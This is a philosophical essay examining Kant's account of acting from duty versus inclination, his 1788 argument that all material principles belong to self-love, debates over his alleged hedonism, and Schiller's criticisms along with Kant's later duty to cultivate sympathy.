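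The text contains strong evidence against the view that an inclination rules out acting from duty. Kant says it is hard to tell whether someone acts from duty when he also has an immediate inclination. If the inclination ruled out acting from duty, this would be easy to tell. He says we can help from duty *even* when no inclination drives us to it, which makes the lack of inclination the extreme case. He also says that everyone has a powerful inclination to happiness, and yet a man can promote his own happiness from duty. Kant uses the grieving man and the cold man because duty is easiest to see when nothing else could be moving the person.

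Hare argues that Kant wants reason to control inclination, not to exclude it. Desire usually supplies what Hare calls the matter of a maxim, the thing a person proposes to do. The moral law supplies its form by requiring that he be able to will the maxim as a universal law. This reading fits Kant's later books well, and Hare relies heavily on them, but in 1785 Kant required more. Suppose a man accepts the duty to help on its own authority, but helps today only because he feels like it. His principle does not rest on inclination, but Kant would still deny that today's action has moral worth, because the man acted from inclination.

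The text therefore supports the reading that inclination may be present but must not be what moves the person. Kant also held a separate claim, that the moral law cannot get its authority from inclination, and this is part of his reason for the requirement. He wrote in the Preface that a precept based on experience, even if only for its motive, can be a practical rule but never a moral law.

In Section I, Kant does not say what happens when duty and sympathy both move someone to help. Korsgaard distinguishes two such people. The first would not always have helped without sympathy to support her sense of duty, and this lowers her moral worth. The second would have helped anyway, so her sympathy does not lower her moral worth, and it adds to her enjoyment.

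Kant also does not exclude all desire from moral action. Walschots argues that for Kant even moral action comes from a desire, though one that differs in kind from all others. Kant says in Section II that a person can take an interest in an action without acting from interest.

This answers the common complaint that Kant prefers people who help reluctantly. A woman who helps from duty has made her neighbour's happiness her purpose, and people are normally pleased when they achieve a purpose, whatever their reason for adopting it. Korsgaard points out that the grieving man and the cold man miss this pleasure because of their grief and coldness, not because they act from duty.

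### The dear self

Kant admits at the start of Section II that experience can never show us "with complete certainty" that anyone has done the right thing purely from duty. He argues that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have, so even when the sharpest self-examination finds nothing except duty that could have moved us to a great sacrifice, the real cause may have been a secret impulse of self-love. If we look closely at people's actions, he says, "we everywhere come upon the dear self."

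Hume's doubts about intricate hidden motives do not resolve Kant's worry. The motive Kant suspects may be quite simple, and we miss it because we would rather not see it.

Kant held that reason commands us to act from duty whether or not anyone has ever done so, and so he did not think that his admission damaged his ethics. For example, he thought we ought to be sincere friends even if there has never been a sincere friend. So nobody can refute him by showing that people rarely act from duty.

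Kant's admission that we cannot see the motives of actions bears on whether people desire the good of others for its own sake, and it is as much a problem for egoists as for their opponents. An egoist cannot establish that self-love lies behind a kind action just by pointing out that it might. Kant sometimes wrote as though he had established this himself, claiming that a close observer comes upon "the dear self" everywhere. It is unclear how anyone could observe this if motives cannot be seen.

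*Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* (2023) offers a partial answer. It argues that Kant denied only that we can know we acted from genuine moral principles, and that he thought we could know our moral failings. A man may know, for example, that he kept quiet to save his job. But that does not entitle anyone to conclude that self-love lay behind another man's kindness when nobody has found it there.

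The same doubt applies to the sympathetic helper. Kant can stipulate that this man has no motive of vanity or self-interest because the man is an invented example. By the standards of Section II, Kant could not have been certain of this about anyone he had met.

But Kant ruled out only complete certainty about motives, and some evidence may still be better than other evidence. We could test someone like the grieving man as we would have tested Lincoln, by seeing whether he still helps once one motive is gone. If he stops helping when he loses his sympathy, sympathy was probably what moved him before. If he carries on, something else must be moving him now, though it need not be duty. He might be ashamed to let his neighbours see him do nothing. An investigator would then have to check whether he helps when no neighbours can see him, and even then could never rule out every other motive.

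## Kant in 1788: why he counted every desire as self-love

In 1785 Kant denied moral worth to the sympathetic helper without asking whose good the man ultimately wanted. Three years later, he seemed to answer that question in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. Its first chapter is set out in definitions, theorems and corollaries. According to Theorem I, a principle that rests on a desired object cannot be a moral law. According to Theorem II, all such principles belong to self-love.

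In Theorem II, Kant classes a father's desire for his sick daughter to recover as self-love, along with a man's desire for his dinner. Kant's ethics depends far more on Theorem I, which does not group the two desires this way.

### Theorem I: why a desire cannot be the basis of a law

Kant calls a principle a maxim if a person regards it as valid only for his own will, and a practical law if it holds for the will of every rational being. A young man who is told to work and save so that he will not be poor in old age may reply that he has other money coming, does not expect to live that long, or can manage on very little. These replies are irrelevant to the rule that he must never make a deceitful promise, because that rule does not depend on what he wants.

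The "matter" of a desire is the object a person wants to bring about. A material principle is one that a person adopts because he already desires some object. Kant's argument about such principles runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a person adopts a principle because he desires an object.
2. Then what moves him is the idea of the object and its relation to him, which Kant calls pleasure in the object's realisation.
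3. Nobody can know before experience whether the idea of an object will please a person, pain him or leave him indifferent.
4. So the principle depends on experience.
5. Rational beings are not all susceptible to the same pleasures in the same degree.
6. A practical law must hold necessarily for every rational being, and we must be able to recognise this necessity without relying on experience.
7. Therefore the principle may be this person's maxim, but it cannot be a law, even for him.

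The words "even for him" matter. A man who loves his neighbours may make it his policy to help them, and the policy may suit him perfectly. But if it rests only on his love, he has no reason to keep it once his love is gone.

Kant says that every finite rational being necessarily wants to be happy, and Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, stresses that Kant thought we could know this without experience. Kant's own claim therefore raises the most obvious objection, because this desire seems to escape steps 3 and 5. Kant answers that "happiness" is only a general name. It gives nobody any guidance until his own feelings settle what would make him happy, and these differ between people and change during one person's life. A universal wish for happiness also does not bring people into agreement. Kant recalls that King Francis I of France pledged to want whatever his brother Charles wanted,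 but they were in conflict because both wanted Milan.

Theorem I does not establish that there are any practical laws. Kant says that if pure reason cannot move the will by itself, all our principles are mere maxims. A follower of Hume could accept every step of the argument for the theorem and conclude that morality consists of principles that suit creatures with human feelings. Kant argues against this later in the chapter. He imagines a ruler who orders a man, on pain of hanging, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he is aware that he ought to. Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and does not try to derive it from anything else. Anyone who thinks that upbringing explains this consciousness will not be persuaded.

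### Theorem II: why all material principles belong to self-love

Kant then argues that material principles are all of one kind:

1. A person adopts a material principle because he desires an object.
2. The object moves him only through the agreeable feeling he expects from its existence.
3. Whether he gets this feeling depends on his capacity to feel, not on his understanding.
4. Happiness is a rational being's consciousness that life is agreeable, without interruption, throughout his existence.
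5. The principle of self-love is to make happiness the supreme ground of choice.
6. Therefore all material principles belong to self-love.

Some philosophers had distinguished higher desires from lower ones by asking whether the pleasing idea came from the understanding or from the senses. Kant replies that where the idea comes from makes no difference if it moves us through pleasure. A man will return an instructive book unread, though he cannot get it again, to avoid missing a hunt. He will walk out of a fine speech to be in time for dinner, or leave a conversation he values for the gaming table. He may even turn away a poor man whom he usually enjoys helping, because he has only enough money for the theatre. Kant argues that the man could not weigh such different things against each other unless the pleasures he expected from them differed only in degree.

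Kant adds that a man who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold was dug out of a mountain or washed out of sand, as long as people accept it everywhere at the same value. Similarly, a man who cares only about enjoyment asks how great a pleasure is, how long it will last, how easily he can get it and how often. The British philosopher Griffiths (1991), in *Kant's Psychological Hedonism*, thought it would be nice if somebody could show that Bentham took his categories for measuring pleasure from Kant.

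Kant admits that some pleasures are more refined than others, such as those of overcoming obstacles and cultivating our talents. These are more in our power than most and do not wear out, but he denies that they move the will in a different way. He compares people who think they do to dabblers in metaphysics who imagine matter so fine that they take it for spirit. He prefers the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who based virtue on the pleasure it promises and was consistent enough to treat all pleasures as the same in kind.

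This is a good argument against the philosophers Kant had in mind. If every desire moves us through expected pleasure, then the book and the hunt differ only in how much they please. But Kant gives little reason to accept premise 2 to anyone who doesn't already. His comparison with gold is about a man who cares only for enjoyment, and we want to know whether the sympathetic helper is such a man.

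Kant comes closest to arguing for the premise when he asks how we could otherwise compare our options. In the lecture notes *History of Modern Ethics*, the American philosopher Darwall finds this argument interesting but curious, "indeed almost offensive." It isn't convincing. The man on his way to the theatre may want to see the play and also want the beggar to eat, but want the play more tonight. We can compare the strength of these desires even if they have different objects, just as we can compare the weight of a loaf and a book even though they are made of different materials. Nor does his choice show that he helps the poor for pleasure on other days, since he may really care about them, but not very much.

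Kant thinks people can choose between duty and inclination, so he cannot hold that every choice requires comparing the options on a common scale. The man threatened with hanging does not compare the pleasure of honesty with the pleasure of staying alive. Kant could reply that this man is instead deciding which motive should come first, but the man with the theatre money might also be deciding that.

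### Wanting a thing with pleasure and wanting the pleasure

Premise 2 also leaves it unclear how pleasure is supposed to be connected with desire. Consider two accounts of the father:

- pleasure at the thought of his daughter's recovery → desire that she recover → care for her
- ultimate desire for pleasure → belief that her recovery will please him → desire that she recover → care for her

Pleasure comes first in both, but it is what he wants only in the second account. In the first, it causes a desire whose object is her recovery, which he may want for its own sake. Suppose somebody offered him a drug that would make him believe she had recovered and give him all the joy of it, while she stayed ill. If he ultimately wanted the joy, he would have a good reason to take the drug. If he ultimately wanted her to recover, he would have none. (Butler had noticed that pleasure often depends on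 a desire for something else, though that does not show which desire is ultimate.)

Kant writes that a person is moved by the agreeable sensation he "expects from the actual existence of the object." This could mean either that expecting pleasure causes him to desire something else, or that pleasure is what he desires. The comparison with gold fits only the second reading, because it works only for a person who does not care where his pleasure comes from. It does not fit the father, who cares a great deal about the source of his.

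When Kant discusses duty, he distinguishes the motive for an act from the satisfaction that follows it. He says that people who do their duty are usually satisfied afterwards and easily mistake this satisfaction for their motive. He compares the mistake to an optical illusion and thinks that even the most experienced people cannot entirely avoid it. He makes a similar objection to Epicurus, who recommended virtue for the peace of mind it brings. Kant argues that only someone who already cares about being virtuous can get peace of mind from virtue, so the promise of peace cannot be what makes him care.

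The father's defenders can give the same reply, that he will be overjoyed when his daughter recovers because he wanted her to. Kant would answer that the order differs in the two cases. Walschots (2017), in *Kant on Moral Satisfaction*, quotes a distinction from one of Kant's later books between "pathological" pleasure, which must come before a person will obey the law, and moral pleasure, which he can feel only if the law comes first. Even if Kant is right about the order, this explains only what causes the father's desire, not what the desire is for.

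Theorem II has another gap, because a person can want one agreeable thing without making lifelong happiness the supreme ground of choice. The man with gout in the *Groundwork* acts on a desire when he indulges himself, but he is hardly following a plan for an agreeable life. The theorem needs a further reason to place this man's principle under happiness as Kant defines it.

Kant's argument depends largely on what he means by pleasure. In a note to the Preface, he says that a definition of desire should not settle in advance whether desire always rests on pleasure. He therefore defines pleasure very abstractly, as the idea that an object or action agrees with the "subjective conditions of life," which he connects with our power to bring about what we think of. If pleasure means little more than being favourably disposed towards something, premise 2 is hard to deny, but a person can be favourably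 disposed towards someone else's recovery without seeking any good of his own. If pleasure means enjoyment, the premise gives the conclusion more support, but Kant then needs evidence that inclination never aims at anything else. Hobbes's premise that every voluntary act aims at the agent's own good had the same ambiguity.

### Theorem I without Theorem II

Darwall thinks that Kant could simply give up the psychology of Theorem II. What he needs is that no contingent desire, whether for pleasure or for anything else, must belong to every being capable of acting on reasons. Although Kant mentions pleasure in his proof of Theorem I, we can easily remove it:

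1. Suppose a person adopts a principle because he desires an object.
2. A rational being might not have had that desire.
3. A practical law must hold necessarily for every rational being.
4. Therefore the principle cannot be a practical law.

This version applies to the father even if he wants his daughter to recover purely for her sake. If the duty to look after a child rested on love, a father who didn't love his daughter would not have that duty, even though he is the one who most needs to be told he has it.

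In a remark on Theorem II, Kant goes further and supposes that all finite rational beings agree completely about what pleases and pains them, and about how to get pleasure and avoid pain. Even then, he says, they could not turn self-love into a practical law, because their agreement would be "only contingent." So his argument does not depend on differences between people. If everyone happened to love their neighbours, a principle of helping them out of love would suit everyone, but it would not bind anyone who stopped loving them. Even if nature made the desire irresistible, it would not create a duty, just as we have no duty to yawn when we see others yawn, though we can hardly avoid it.

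The contingency argument is much stronger than the argument about pleasure, and evidence about human motives cannot refute it. If psychologists found that everyone sometimes wants the good of others for its own sake, that would be the kind of agreement Kant had already imagined. But the argument also establishes less, since someone may agree that the father's duty does not come from love and still give him credit for acting from love. To deny him that credit, Kant also needs his 1785 claim about moral worth.

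The argument also does not settle what the moral law tells us to do. Cummiskey, in *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, points out that Kant's arguments concern the motive and justification of moral principles. Even if they succeed, they leave room for a duty to bring about as much good as possible. A utilitarian could hold that reason requires everyone to promote the general happiness, whatever they want. Kerstein, in *Kant's Search for the Supreme Principle of Morality*, likewise rejects Kant's general argument that all rivals to his principle must be material. Instead, he tests the rivals one by one against eight criteria. One criterion is that recognising the principle as a law must give a person enough incentive to follow it.

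If Cummiskey and Kerstein are right, Kant cannot reach his own principle just by ruling out principles that rest on desire. Their objection doesn't support basing morality on sympathy, though, because the utilitarian duty they leave open would bind even someone with no sympathy.

### The happiness of others

Under Theorem IV, which says that moral laws come only from the will's own law-giving, Kant says explicitly that a rational being can will the happiness of others. Every act of will has an object, and the happiness of others may be that object. But it must not determine his maxim. If it did, Kant says, we would have to assume that everyone not only finds a rational satisfaction in the welfare of others but also needs it, as sympathetic people do. He says he cannot assume this need in every rational being, and "not at all in God."

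Kant then explains how the happiness of others can become an object of the will without depending on sympathy. Suppose my maxim starts from the wish for my own happiness, as I may assume every finite being wishes for its own. I can turn this maxim into a law only if I extend it to include the happiness of others. So I am obliged to promote their happiness because my maxim must be fit to be a universal law, whether or not I already wanted them to be happy.

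Kant's objection to sympathy here is the same as in Theorem I. He says that some people lack the sympathetic man's need, not that the man is really after his own pleasure. Yet a few sentences earlier, he says that all material rules depend on private happiness. These remarks are consistent if Kant counts a man's wish for other people's happiness as part of the man's own happiness simply because the wish is one of his needs.

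Kant certainly had the idea of an inclination directed at other people's good. *Do good people love themselves?*, a paper on his account of self-love, quotes student notes from his 1784 lectures, which describe benevolent love as a "wish and inclination to promote the happiness of others." This looks much like an altruistic desire, though we can't tell from the notes whether it aims at others' happiness for its own sake. The paper also suggests why Kant could still class it under self-love. When he discusses what moves people to act, he uses "self-love" to mean the more or less systematic attempt to satisfy one's inclinations, which need not involve fondness for oneself.

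Kant could still be severe about generous inclinations. Later in the *Critique*, he says that inclinations change, grow when we indulge them, and leave a greater emptiness behind. A rational being therefore always finds them burdensome and wishes to be rid of them, though he cannot be. Kant includes the inclination to beneficence, which he admits can make moral maxims much more effective, but says it cannot produce any. If compassion comes before a person has considered his duty, and decides the matter for him, Kant calls it "even annoying to right thinking persons." It confuses their considered maxims, and they wish to be free of it.

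Walschots explains that this passage belongs to an account of self-contentment, the satisfaction people feel when they are aware of having acted morally. For Kant this satisfaction is only negative, a partial and temporary relief from the discontent that inclinations bring. The passage is unfair to kindness, though given this context it is not a general attack on it. A craving for praise may well grow the more a man indulges it, but the father's wish for his daughter's recovery does not grow when she recovers, and he would be horrified to lose it while she was ill.

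Kant's complaint about timing, that compassion can move us before we have worked out what we ought to do, is better. A doctor with one free bed may want to give it to the patient who is crying, and may find that wish a nuisance when the quiet patient is in more danger. This gives her reason to wish that her compassion didn't influence her until she had examined both patients, but not to wish that she had no compassion.

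### Was Kant a hedonist about desire?

Griffiths writes that Kant "appears to be a thoroughgoing psychological hedonist," at least when he describes people as we observe them in experience. The qualification matters because Kant also regarded people as free beings who can act from duty, which no hedonist can allow. Darwall agrees that the reasoning for Theorem II shows Kant to be a psychological hedonist. Griffiths does not know where Kant got the view, but he thinks Locke and the French philosopher Helvétius are likelier sources than Hobbes, whom he does not consider a hedonist at all.

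On this reading Theorem II is at least a serious argument, because if every inclination aims at pleasure, it is easy to see why Kant puts them all under self-love. But a single inclination with some other ultimate object is enough to refute the argument. The reading also makes Kant's sympathetic man hard to tell from his shopkeeper, as Korsgaard complained, and it supports the British philosopher Philippa Foot's 1972 charge of hedonism against Kant.

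Iain Morrisson defended a more complicated version in *Kant and the Role of Pleasure in Moral Action* (2008). According to Louden's review, Morrisson holds that Kant's account of how desires form commits him to a kind of hedonism, but that people who act on their desires are still free and still act on principles. Morrisson adds that respect for the moral law is a feeling and motivates us much as other feelings do, which gives Kant a unified account of action. But Kant wrote in the *Critique* that reason determines the will without any intervening feeling of pleasure, "not even of pleasure in the law itself", so anyone who thinks respect works like an ordinary feeling has to reconcile that view with this sentence.

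The American philosopher Andrews Reath rejects the hedonist reading of Kant. He holds that pleasure explains how inclinations arise, not what they aim at. For example, a man might begin visiting an old neighbour because he enjoyed her stories, and because of that pleasure come to want her to be comfortable.

Herman (2007), in *The Will and its Objects*, separates pleasure from desire in a related way, relying mainly on Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In her view, Kantian pleasure is a "toward-relation", a living being's orientation towards something it might act on. A hungry person smells new bread, is drawn to it, and then wants it. Someone who sees a stranger in need and recognises that she ought to help also becomes drawn to helping, but here the recognition produces the pleasure. On Herman's reading, every desire involves pleasure in this sense, whether the pleasure comes before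 or after the desire, and Kant does not confuse this pleasure with pleasure as a goal.

Reath and Herman give Kant a much more believable psychology. But if inclinations can aim at other people's comfort, Theorem II no longer shows that they are self-serving. Herman's account is also hard to reconcile with the *Critique*, where Kant asks how long a pleasure lasts and how often a person can repeat it, because those questions make more sense about enjoyment than about an orientation.

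Pendlebury explains why such inclinations might still come under self-love. He notes that most of Kant's definitions of happiness involve the satisfaction of inclinations, and he takes a person's happiness to be the systematic satisfaction of that person's inclinations, a "big end with little ends in it." Inclinations can conflict, so a person has to choose ones that fit together and that he can satisfy over a whole life. Bad people ask only whether an end fits, while good people also ask whether the moral law permits it. Pendlebury denies that this commits Kant to thinking that inclinations aim at pleasure.

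The father's wish for his daughter's recovery could be one of the little ends that make up his happiness, even if he wants it for her sake. Theorem II then becomes quite plausible, but "self-love" now means only that a man pursues the things he wants, which may include other people's good, and no longer that he is after something for himself. Butler had denied that benevolence counts as self-love merely because the desire is the benevolent man's own. Kant, as Pendlebury reads him, does not make quite that mistake, since he exempts duty and refers to a whole system of ends, but his use of the word could easily mislead.

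Some of the disagreement is about happiness, not desire. Rohlf (2013), in *Happiness in Kant and Rousseau*, holds that happiness for Kant consists in satisfying one's desires, not in feeling pleasure. A German article, *Kant's hedonism*, finds in the *Critique* a "prudential hedonism", the view that pleasure is what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Kant's definition of happiness as the consciousness of an agreeable life favours the hedonist reading. But even if happiness is pleasure, it does not follow that people want nothing else. Someone might think that a good life is a pleasant one and still give up some pleasure for a friend.

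### Where inclinations come from

Both sides of the hedonism dispute assume that inclinations are feelings that come over us, which reason must then accept or refuse. Some recent writers on Kant doubt this. If they are right, Kant may also have been wrong to call inclination "blind and slavish."

The American philosopher Tamar Schapiro defends a version of the traditional picture, for reasons Merritt sets out in *Kant and Psychological Monism*. Inclinations seem to arise in us without our choosing them. We cannot get rid of one just by deciding to, and we do not hold people responsible for having an inclination in the way we hold them responsible for acting on it. Schapiro concludes that inclinations come from a part of us that is not rational, an "inner animal" that issues commands for the human being to endorse or reject. She thinks an inclination is already a way of being moved to act,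 and so is not a mere event like a hiccup.

Schapiro's account preserves Kant's contrast between what happens in us and what we do. But Merritt finds it mysterious how something non-rational could prompt a person to reflect on reasons. The account also has trouble explaining the father's desire. He wants his daughter to finish her medicine and get back to school, and it is hard to imagine an animal issuing that command.

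Merritt argues that Kant thought differently. He defined inclination as habitual desire, and most of our habitual desires last because habits of thought and attention take time to change, not because they come from outside reason. On Merritt's account, a person forms an inclination by repeatedly accepting a maxim, usually without putting it into words. For example, a man who has stopped for stranded drivers for twenty years sees a car on the verge and feels inclined to pull over before he has thought about it. But this inclination contains his long-held view that a stranded driver is a reason to stop. He is partly responsible for it, as he would be for an inclination to drive past.

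On Merritt's view, an inclination can be rational in the sense that only a rational being could have it, without meeting the standards of good reasoning. A spiteful inclination may be rational only in the first sense. But if she is right, it is harder for Kant to treat sympathy as a matter of luck. The driver's sympathy responds to other people's needs because he has spent twenty years treating those needs as reasons. A Kantian can still say that the driver has not asked whether stopping is his duty, but can no longer call his motive blind.

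Wilson (2016), in *Habitual Desire*, also argues against Schapiro that inclinations, in Kant's sense, do not come directly from a non-rational source. Wilson adds that they are dispositions, not desires a person feels at a particular moment. This fits the father well, since he still cares about his daughter when he is asleep in the chair. It fits the *Critique* less well, because Kant's man with the theatre money weighs the pleasures he expects this evening, and his choice is weak evidence of any lasting disposition to help the poor.

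Pendlebury thinks Kant can allow for inclinations that do not originate in reason. On this reading, they matter to deliberation because reason already has happiness as one of its ends, not because they are disguised judgments. This is closer to Kant's words than Merritt's account, but it means the driver's sympathy deserves no more credit than a liking for fast cars would.

In *Bad Debt*, Ebels-Duggan prefers replacing Kant's conception of inclination to reinterpreting it. She thinks he inherited it from Hume, and she blames it for his view that virtue depends only on the strength of will with which we manage our desires, not on what we desire. She argues that Kantians can adopt a better view of desire and still hold that reason can motivate us. They would have to give up Theorem II, at least as Kant stated it, and the claim that whether a man wants his neighbours to do well or badly makes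 no difference to his virtue.

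## Kant's later account of sympathy and his first critics, 1793–1840

In 1793 the German poet and playwright Friedrich Schiller complained that Kant made virtue look like a permanent war against one's own feelings. Kant replied within a year, and in a 1797 book on the virtues he told people to cultivate their sympathy. This did not satisfy the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who argued around 1840 that compassion is the only motive with any moral worth.

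### Schiller's noble soul

Schiller agreed with much more of Kant's ethics than his reputation suggests. *Dispute with Kant* (Beiser 2005), a chapter of a book on Schiller, quotes a letter in which Schiller says that only actions done from respect for the law are moral, and that inclination, however refined, cannot replace that respect.

Schiller objected to the way Kant presented duty. In the old English translation in *The Aesthetical Essays*, he says that Kant does so "with a harshness enough to ruffle the Graces", the goddesses of charm, and might tempt a feeble mind to look for moral perfection in a monastery. He excused Kant as "the Draco of his time", after the severe Athenian lawgiver, because he thought people had confused morality with pleasure for so long that they needed a shock. But he asked why Kant should cast suspicion on the unselfish inclinations of the noblest hearts just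 because worse inclinations often pass for virtue.

Schiller accepted that a man's pleasure in doing right does not show that he acted from duty. But he thought we are meant to be moral beings, not to perform a series of moral acts, and he called virtue "an inclination for duty." He wrote that an enemy we merely knock down can get up again, while one we have made peace with is really beaten. He thought poorly of anyone who trusts his feelings so little that he has to check them against the moral law every time.

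In what Schiller called a noble soul, duty and inclination agree so well that the person can safely let feeling guide his conduct. He makes painful sacrifices as easily as if he were following an instinct. Yet Schiller says that none of these actions counts as a merit, since nobody earns merit by satisfying an instinct. So even Kant's best-known critic on this subject gave the person moral credit for having become someone who feels that way, rather than for any particular kindness that came from feeling.

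Schiller needed a way to tell a person whose reason has trained his feelings to agree with duty from one who is merely good-natured, and he proposed a test much like Kant's case of the grieving man. Suppose a warm-hearted magistrate has to try his own son. If his feelings have agreed with duty only by luck, he will let his love for the boy decide the case. If his reason has trained them, it can take back control, and he will do justice though he suffers greatly for it. Schiller called this dignity, and he thought everyone would sometimes need it, because nobody achieves complete harmony between feeling and duty.

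Commentators disagree about whether Schiller's essay "On Grace and Dignity" objects to Kant. Klemme reads Schiller as criticising an ethics that leaves no room for grace. Sommer (2016), in *Beauty, Grace and Morality in Schiller's 'On Grace and Dignity'*, argues in effect that Schiller cannot have meant to refute Kant's separation of duty from inclination, because he had to accept it before he could try to reconcile the two. Beiser argues that "inclination" in the essay describes how a person acts, not why. Two men may both visit a sick friend out of duty, but if one goes resentfully and the other gladly, only the second acts with grace.

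Beiser's reading makes Schiller consistent with Kant, but it doesn't explain Schiller's remark about merit. If the noble soul acted because the act was right, and did so gladly, Schiller would have had no reason to deny it merit. He seems to have wanted feeling to be part of what moved the noble soul to act.

### Kant's reply and the joke about friends

Kant answered Schiller in a long note in the second edition of his *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1794). He praised Schiller's "masterly treatise" but refused to associate grace with duty, because duty binds us and grace is free of constraint. When duty alone is the subject, he wrote, the Graces "keep a respectful distance." But he also held that virtue has a joyful temperament. He thought that someone who does his duty in a cowed and slavish spirit secretly hates the law, and that being happy in doing one's duty is a sign of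 genuine virtue.

This is a real concession, because it makes a good man's pleasure evidence in his favour. But the evidence is weak, because the cheerful helper of 1785 also enjoyed what he did, and an onlooker could not tell whether a man's pleasure came from doing his duty or from spreading joy.

Neither Kant nor Schiller was quite as satisfied as he sounded. Beiser reports that Kant criticised Schiller severely in his lectures, and that Schiller told a friend in 1795 that Kant's note had not satisfied him. Beiser thinks their lasting disagreement was about the purpose of life, not moral motives. Kant held that morality alone is the supreme good, while Schiller saw it as one part of a complete human life, in which people also develop their senses and individuality for their own sake.

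A few years after the essay, Schiller published some comic verses that philosophers have quoted ever since. In them, a man says he gladly serves his friends, "but alas I do it with pleasure", and worries that he is therefore not virtuous. The answer is that he must try to despise them, and then do "with aversion what your duty commands."

Schiller's joke fails as an attack on Kant. Kant never said that pleasure spoils a good action, and the man would not become more virtuous by despising his friends; his motive would only be easier to see. Beiser thinks Schiller knew this and was mocking a common misreading, since Schiller had defended Kant against it in the essay.

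Still, Kant would have taken the man's doubt seriously. Because the man likes his friends, he has never found out whether he would help them if he didn't like them. Kant could have told him to make sure he would help them even then, and to go on enjoying their company.

### How an inclination moves the will

It is natural to think of desires as forces. A man's sympathy pulls him towards a neighbour's door, his love of comfort pulls him back to his chair, and the stronger pull wins. In the *Religion*, Kant rejects this account. An incentive can determine a person's will, he says, only if the person "has incorporated it into his maxim", which means making it a general rule for his own conduct. The American philosopher Henry Allison later called this the incorporation thesis. The difference is easy to see if we write out the two accounts:

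- sympathy → help, unless a stronger desire gets in the way
- sympathy → a rule of treating sympathy as a reason to help → help

On the second account, the sympathetic man acts on a policy, something like "I help people when I feel sorry for them", and not simply on a feeling. He is responsible for this policy, though he may never have put it into words. This also changes how we should understand Kant's 1788 example of the man who turns away a beggar because he wants to go to the theatre. The greater pleasure determines what the man does only because he has made it his rule to follow the greater pleasure.

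Kant adopted the thesis because he thought that we can hold people responsible only for what they freely choose. If an inclination could move a man without his consent, the act would not be his own, and he would deserve neither credit nor blame. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that we have such freedom. It also fits badly with Kant's description of weakness. He says that a frail person has adopted the moral law, but that when the time comes to follow it, the law is "the weaker (in comparison with inclination)." That sounds like one force overcoming another. To save the thesis, we would have to say that the frail person briefly adopts a different rule, perhaps one that allows an exception on this occasion.

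Kant thought that everyone adopts both the moral law and self-love, and that good and bad people differ only in which one they make a condition of the other. A good man pursues his own happiness as long as duty allows it, and a bad man does his duty as long as he doesn't have to give up too much happiness. Kant considered the inclinations themselves innocent. Beiser points to a passage in which Kant says that trying to root them out is not only futile but wrong, although in 1788 Kant had written that every rational being must wish to be rid of them.

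Kant became harsher about sympathy, though this change might have been expected to favor it. He wrote that a man who needs ambition, self-love or even "a kindly instinct such as sympathy" to make him do right does so only by accident and, "despite all his good deeds, is nevertheless evil." In 1785 he had called such a man amiable and deserving of praise. Kant used "evil" here in a technical sense, for anyone who does not put the moral law first, and he thought that even the best people have a tendency not to.

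Even so, the argument overlooks a possibility. Kant claims that when the law does not determine a person's choice in a moral matter, some incentive contrary to the law must have done so. But a man who takes soup to his neighbour because he is sorry for her is not acting against any law, and he may never have had to decide whether he would break one for her sake.

In the same book, Kant places the care of offspring under "physical and purely mechanical self-love", along with self-preservation and the desire for company. He counts all three as predispositions to good, but this classification again puts the father who sits up with his sick daughter under self-love. This time Kant does not mention an expected pleasure. He seems to call the father's care self-love because it comes from nature and needs no reasoning. We can't infer from that whose good the father wants.

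### The duty of love

*The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) contains the account of virtue that Schiller had been waiting for. In it, Kant says that we have a duty to adopt two ends, our own perfection and the happiness of others. Our own happiness cannot be a duty, he argues, because we already want it, and the perfection of others cannot be one because nobody can make another person good.

Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, stress how much thought Kant gave to helping people well. He held that we must help other adults to be happy as they understand happiness, not as we do, though we may refuse to give them things we think will do them no good. We must also not humiliate them. Kant harshly criticized rich men who enjoy their own generosity when it requires no sacrifice, calling this "a way of reveling in moral feelings." He also doubted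 whether their gifts deserve to be called beneficence, since their wealth is mostly a result of government injustice.

Suppose a woman drives her elderly neighbour to his chess club every week because she thinks she ought to help people and knows that he loves chess. She has made his happiness her end. If his nephew takes him one week, she is just as pleased. In Kant's view, duty can lead a person to want someone else's good, and this is hard to distinguish from an altruistic desire. The 1788 argument about self-love does not apply to her, because she was first moved by duty rather than by the expectation of pleasure.

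Kant again makes the duty to love a practical one, a "maxim of benevolence (practical love)" that leads to beneficence. But he adds that the feeling of love often follows. A man who often helps people and succeeds eventually comes to love them. Kant therefore takes the command to love your neighbour to mean that you should first do him good, and that this will lead you to love him.

Kant then adds that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural feelings of compassion and to use them as a means to taking an active part in other people's lives. He concludes that we should seek out the places where poor people lack the necessities of life, and not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings.

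Kant's advice to seek out sympathetic feelings is odd, because he had just praised the Stoic sage for saying, of a friend he could not save, "What is it to me?" Kant argued that if I cannot help a sufferer and let his pain infect me, two people suffer instead of one, and there cannot be a duty to add to the evils in the world.

### What sympathy is for

Kant says that nature gave us compassion to do what the thought of duty might not accomplish alone. On this reading, sympathy supports people whose sense of duty is weak. But in 1793 he had described needing any incentive besides the moral law as impurity, a form of evil. We can reconcile the two passages by distinguishing the policy of cultivating sympathy from the actions that sympathy later causes. A woman who knows that she is lazy might cultivate her sympathy from duty, by visiting a hospital regularly so that she will find it harder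 to ignore sick people. If pity alone then makes her help someone, that action still has no moral worth by Kant's 1785 standard.

Sympathy might also help us notice who needs help. A man can sincerely accept that he should help people and still not know that the family across the street has no coal. If he has spent time with poor families and let what he saw affect him, he is more likely to notice that no smoke is coming from their chimney. This reading explains Kant's advice about prisons and sickrooms better than any other. It also avoids the problem of impurity, because the man's feelings help him see where he is needed, while duty can still be his reason for going. But it does not account for Kant's claim that compassion gets us to act.

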